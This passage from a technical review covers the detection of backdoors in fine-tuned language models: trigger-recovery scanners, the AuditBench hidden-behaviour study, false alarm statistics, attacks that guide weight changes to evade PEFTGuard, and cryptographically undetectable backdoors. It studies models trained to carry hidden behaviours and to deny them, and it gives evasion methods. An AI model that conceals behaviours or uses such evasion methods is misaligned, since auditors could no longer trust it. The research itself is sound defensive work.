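Running the model is the best available check when weight thresholds don't carry over. Lelle's behavioural threshold worked on two new base models, and Bulut's comparison of outputs found most of the adapter trojans that the weight summary missed. The auditor should run the exact file or combination of files that users will run, at the same precision.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft comes closest to a check that works across training methods. It works in four stages.

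1. It gives the model the formatting that precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs, varying the sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string x in front of ordinary prompts p and computes

   L(x) = average over p of [γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div].

L_attn is low if the model pays little attention to x while processing the prompt, L_ent is low if the model becomes unusually certain of its output, and L_div is low if its normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal. The detector then tests the ten candidates with the lowest L. It flags the model if one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to different questions or, in a test for trojans that write insecure code, at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

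The candidate doesn't have to be the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the trojan about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 trojaned versions of the model Phi-4-mini, three each with full fine-tuning, LoRA, 4-bit QLoRA and 8-bit QLoRA, and the scanner caught all 12. No weight-based detector has a comparable result across full fine-tunes and adapters. The scanner also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code, all of them full fine-tunes. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests on quantised checkpoints or on merges of several fine-tunes.

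Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner works best when the trojan produces a fixed response, it can miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that also process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model so that near-misses of the trigger don't activate the trojan. Even a good clue about the trigger may not be enough to activate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a model that drops its safety rules when a prompt is placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*. The method came close by pointing to role-play as an archaic character, but none of the prompts it found activated the trojan.

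A human auditor or AI agent then has to turn such leads into a conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each version, they trained one LoRA adapter to produce the behaviour and another to stop the model confessing it, then summed the two. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

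With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write many text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse, and a tool that found relevant evidence didn't always help. For one model that cheats on programming tests, a tool pointed to features of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A bare trojan score would probably help an agent even less, because the agent couldn't use it to decide what to ask.

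One of AuditBench's 14 behaviours resembles a trojan: the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. When the tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Like Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, this approach relies on what the model has learned about its training prompts. But most AuditBench behaviours have no secret trigger, and none of the tools compares the model's weights with the base model's. Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour, so it can't measure false alarms on clean models.

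### When the base is unknown

Without the base model, an auditor can still multiply a LoRA adapter's factors together, and PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT need only the product. But the auditor can't run the adapter or compute a DoRA adapter's effective update. The auditor also can't be sure which calibration set applies, since different base models can have matrices of the same size.

With a full-sized model, the auditor has only the raw weights. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier can work on these, but it needs labelled models from the same source, which an auditor with a single download doesn't have. Running the model is more useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs neither the base model nor a clean copy, whereas both of Bulut's methods need the base model.

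### A fair test across formats

Existing results don't show how much of a detector's failure is due to the format, because the data, the trojan's strength or the training settings often change along with the format. A fair test would begin with pairs of datasets that differ only in the poisoned examples. For each pair and random seed, the testers would train clean and trojaned models with LoRA, AdaLoRA, DoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same trigger throughout. They would then make quantised and merged versions of these models.

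Some of the clean models should be trained on the trigger phrase with correct answers, and others on the attacker's outputs without a trigger. PADBench lacks both controls. The testers should also measure the attack success rate in every final file, since quantising or merging may have disabled the trojan. They should report weak trojans separately instead of dropping them.

To measure transfer, the testers would train the detector on all formats but one and test it on the remaining one, then do the same with base models. All files from one dataset and seed must stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a detector trained on a full-precision model could recognise that model's 4-bit copy in the test. The report should include the AUC, the detection and false alarm rates, and how often the detector abstained.

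The testers should fix the thresholds before they build the test set. Bulut fixed the thresholds, the prompt and the criteria for success in advance, including a limit of 9 false alarms on 320 clean models. Bulut had another language model propose trojans, so that the designer of the detector wasn't the only one choosing what it had to find. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to vary the training as well. Averaged across tools, their agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the types covered the same 14 behaviours.

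### How many clean models a test needs

If a detector's true false alarm rate is p, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of raising no false alarm on n independent clean models. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the testers need n large enough that a detector with a rate of 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 clean models with no false alarms, or 473 with one. The same calculation gives upper bounds for published results.

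| Test | Clean models | False alarms | 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle's behavioural threshold on new base models | 2 | 0 | 78% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| A typical PADBench test set, no errors | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Bulut's weight summary, full fine-tunes | 320 | 7 | 4.1% |
| Smallest test for a bound below 1% | 299 | 0 | just under 1% |

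The models must be independent, so each needs its own seed and data, as Bulut's 320 models had. The bound also applies only to clean models like those in the test. Covering six formats on three base models would take 299 clean files for each of the 18 combinations, or 5,382 in all. If four of the formats need their own training, that means 3,588 clean training runs, and the files for the other two formats can be made from the resulting models. This is practical for small models. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 versions of a 270-million-parameter model in 38.5 hours on one workstation.

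### Screening a repository

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false flags when trojans are rare. Suppose a repository has 10,000 models, 10 of them trojaned, and a detector has the rates that Bulut measured on full fine-tunes, 85% detection and 2.2% false alarms. It flags

0.85 × 10 = 8.5 trojaned models and 0.022 × 9,990 = 220 clean ones.

Only about one in 27 flagged models is trojaned, and the detector misses one or two trojaned models. The next table varies the false alarm rate and keeps the detection rate at 85%.

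| False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.07%, Bulut's upper bound | 8.5 | 407 | 2% |
| 2.2% | 8.5 | 220 | 4% |
| 1% | 8.5 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.085% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 50% |

Showing that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.085% would require testing about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm. The figure of 10 trojaned models is an assumption. A real repository also holds many formats for which nobody has measured either rate.

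A repository therefore shouldn't remove models because of a flag like this, but it can use the flags to decide which models to examine further. They narrow 10,000 models to about 228, few enough for a slower check such as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. The second check has to use different evidence. When Bulut had the same language model review 31 of the weight summaries again, it gave the same verdict every time, so repeating a review is unlikely to remove false alarms. If the second check wrongly flagged 1% of clean models and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about two of the 220 false flags would remain. Nobody has shown that weight readers and behavioural tests err independently.

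The same flag is more likely to be correct when a buyer already has grounds for suspicion. If one in ten of a supplier's models were trojaned, a flag would be correct 81% of the time.

### Attackers who know the detector

These calculations assume that attackers don't respond to the detector. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against attackers who do. They used a copy of the detector, with the same training data and settings, to guide changes to an adapter's weights. The table compares guided changes with random noise by how many altered adapters the original PEFTGuard accepted as clean.

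| Change to the weights | Accepted as clean | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Strong random noise | 0% | 64.6% | 79.3% |
| One large guided step | 92% | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| Many guided steps, small limit | 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Many guided steps, medium limit | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Many guided steps, large limit | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
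| Optimised change, mild setting | 34% | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Optimised change, stronger setting | 87% | 97.0% | 57.0% |

Random noise never fooled the detector, even when it badly damaged the model. Guided changes did, and most of them hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

The loss of attack success may also hinder an attacker less than the 45.5% average at the large limit suggests. The standard deviation is 48 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average. If this is the spread across adapters, as seems likely, nearly every trojan worked either almost always or almost never. An attacker could make a few adapters, test them and publish one whose trojan still worked.

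An attacker with a less accurate copy of the detector might do worse at evading it. Auditors can make the detector harder to copy by training it on private adapters instead of the public PADBench collection, but Sun and colleagues did not test how much this helps. Training on private adapters would not stop an attacker from moving the trojan to a module that the detector ignores.

### Trojans that no efficient detector can find

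There is also a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some trojans are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. Their main example is a classifier with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The training algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and leaves them fixed. It learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the client's data but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ · k is always close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or −3/2, for some secret vector k. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period. Since

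cos(2π(z + 1/2)) = −cos(2πz),

every term changes sign and the classification flips. The vector k alters only a small part of the input.

Detecting the trojan requires recognizing that the gᵢ share a pattern along one unknown direction. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no detector that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

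Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a limit on behavioural tests. An attacker can add to any classifier a mechanism that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the output if it finds one. Without the secret signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But they don't try to hide the mechanism, so an auditor who reads the weights might find it.

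The result about weights doesn't imply that poisoned fine-tunes are undetectable. It requires an attacker who controls the random numbers and a network whose first layer keeps its initial random weights. Practical networks are trained further, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who call their construction a proof of concept, leave open whether such a trojan can survive that training. They also think that trojans made by poisoning data probably leave detectable traces. The theorem also doesn't cover a fine-tune of a trusted base, where the auditor examines the change that training made to the weights.

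If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient detector that can certify any network as free of trojans. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss two defences that don't depend on detection. A client could require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm with properly random numbers. Or the client could add noise to every input and average the results, which works only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes. For organisations that use models from outside suppliers, Reese and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring it in use.
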